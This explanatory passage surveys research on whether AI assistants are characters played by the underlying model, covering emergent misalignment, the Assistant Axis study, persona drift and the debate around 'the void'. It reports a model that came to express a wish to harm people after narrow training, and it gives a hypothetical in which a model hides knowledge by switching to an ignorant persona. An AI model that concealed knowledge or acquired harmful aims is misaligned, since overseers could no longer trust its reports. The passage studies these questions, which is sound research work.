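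A stronger argument is that training a model on one narrow task can change its other behaviour. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, and it began to express a wish to harm people. A model trained on the same code did not become broadly harmful when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code. Insecure code that nobody asked for suggests a malicious or careless programmer, while the same code written on request suggests someone who follows instructions. The framing of a training example seems to affect what a model learns from it about its own character, much as the framing of a prompt affects which writer GPT-3 imitates.

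Other results show that the training does more than choose a character for the assistant's turn. In one version of the test where a model predicts a user's coin flip, heads meant a dice calculation and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave heads 88% of the time and tails 1%. The base model treated the coin as fair, as a pure predictor of what users write would. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may have carried over to the model's other characters, or that the model itself may have acquired the preferences.

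The internal evidence mostly suggests continuity between base and tuned models. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which under 1% of the features that researchers found in a tuned model were absent from its base model. They warn that features carried over from the base model may simply be easier to find and interpret.

### Where the assistant sits among other characters

*The Assistant Axis* (2026), which Lindsey also worked on, compares how three open models represent the assistant and other characters internally. Each model played 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and gave up to 1,200 answers in each. The researchers averaged each model's internal activity for each role and looked for the direction along which these averages differed most.

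In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as evaluators and consultants. The order of the roles was nearly the same in each pair of models, with correlations above 0.92. The ordinary assistant was 3% of the range from the professional end. The main directions together accounted for 19% to 34% of the variation in activity during ordinary chats, so most of that variation has little to do with which character the model is playing.

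The researchers then tested what this direction does. When they told Alibaba's Qwen 3 that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that Alibaba had developed it. When they pushed its activity away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. When they pushed further, models often became mystical or poetic. Without this push, a tuned model often remains the assistant and treats a profession as a job to do. This may partly explain why telling such a model it is an expert improves accuracy so little, although the researchers did not measure accuracy in this test.

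A conversation can also move a model along this direction. For each of four subjects, other AI models played the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to their usual character when helping with code or writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of AI and self-awareness. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell along the direction, so the prompt still helps determine who seems to be speaking, even in a tuned model.

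### How much does the character explain?

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant character accounts for everything an AI assistant does. At one extreme, the model could be like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. At the other, it could be an alien creature, which AI researchers call a shoggoth, that wears the character as a mask and could take it off. Between these extremes, the model might have a simple mechanism for switching characters.

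Their example of switching involves two invented characters. Alice knows about events up to 2025 and Bob only up to 2020. Suppose a developer trains the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case Bob's "I don't know" is honest, but the model still has the information, and studying Bob alone would not reveal that.

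Much of the argument about this picture followed nostalgebraist's essay *the void* (2025). The essay claims, among other things, that writing about how future AI might go wrong can shape the assistant, because that writing ends up in the training text. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agreed with almost everything in the essay but doubted that this effect was substantial. Marks and colleagues cite a later experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026). Adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the training text made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better.

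One critical comment on *the void* is that many different characters, including some that are only pretending, could give acceptable answers throughout training. Good behaviour in training would then not show which character the developer had selected. The assistant would still be a character, but knowing this would be less useful for predicting what it will do in a new situation. In *Humans Are Voids Too*, Kind (2025) instead questions the contrast between models and people, pointing out that people also speak as characters, for instance when they act or change how they talk to suit the company. Playing a part therefore doesn't by itself separate a model from a person.

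It is also unclear whether the picture is becoming more or less accurate as developers train their models more. Marks and colleagues write that they didn't find it a weaker guide to behaviour during 2025, when such training grew considerably. In the title of an April 2026 post, nostalgebraist wrote that assistant personas "seem increasingly incoherent", and the post calls this a subjective observation. Both are impressions, and a better test would take models from several years, measure each assistant's traits in one kind of task, and check how well they predict its behaviour in another.
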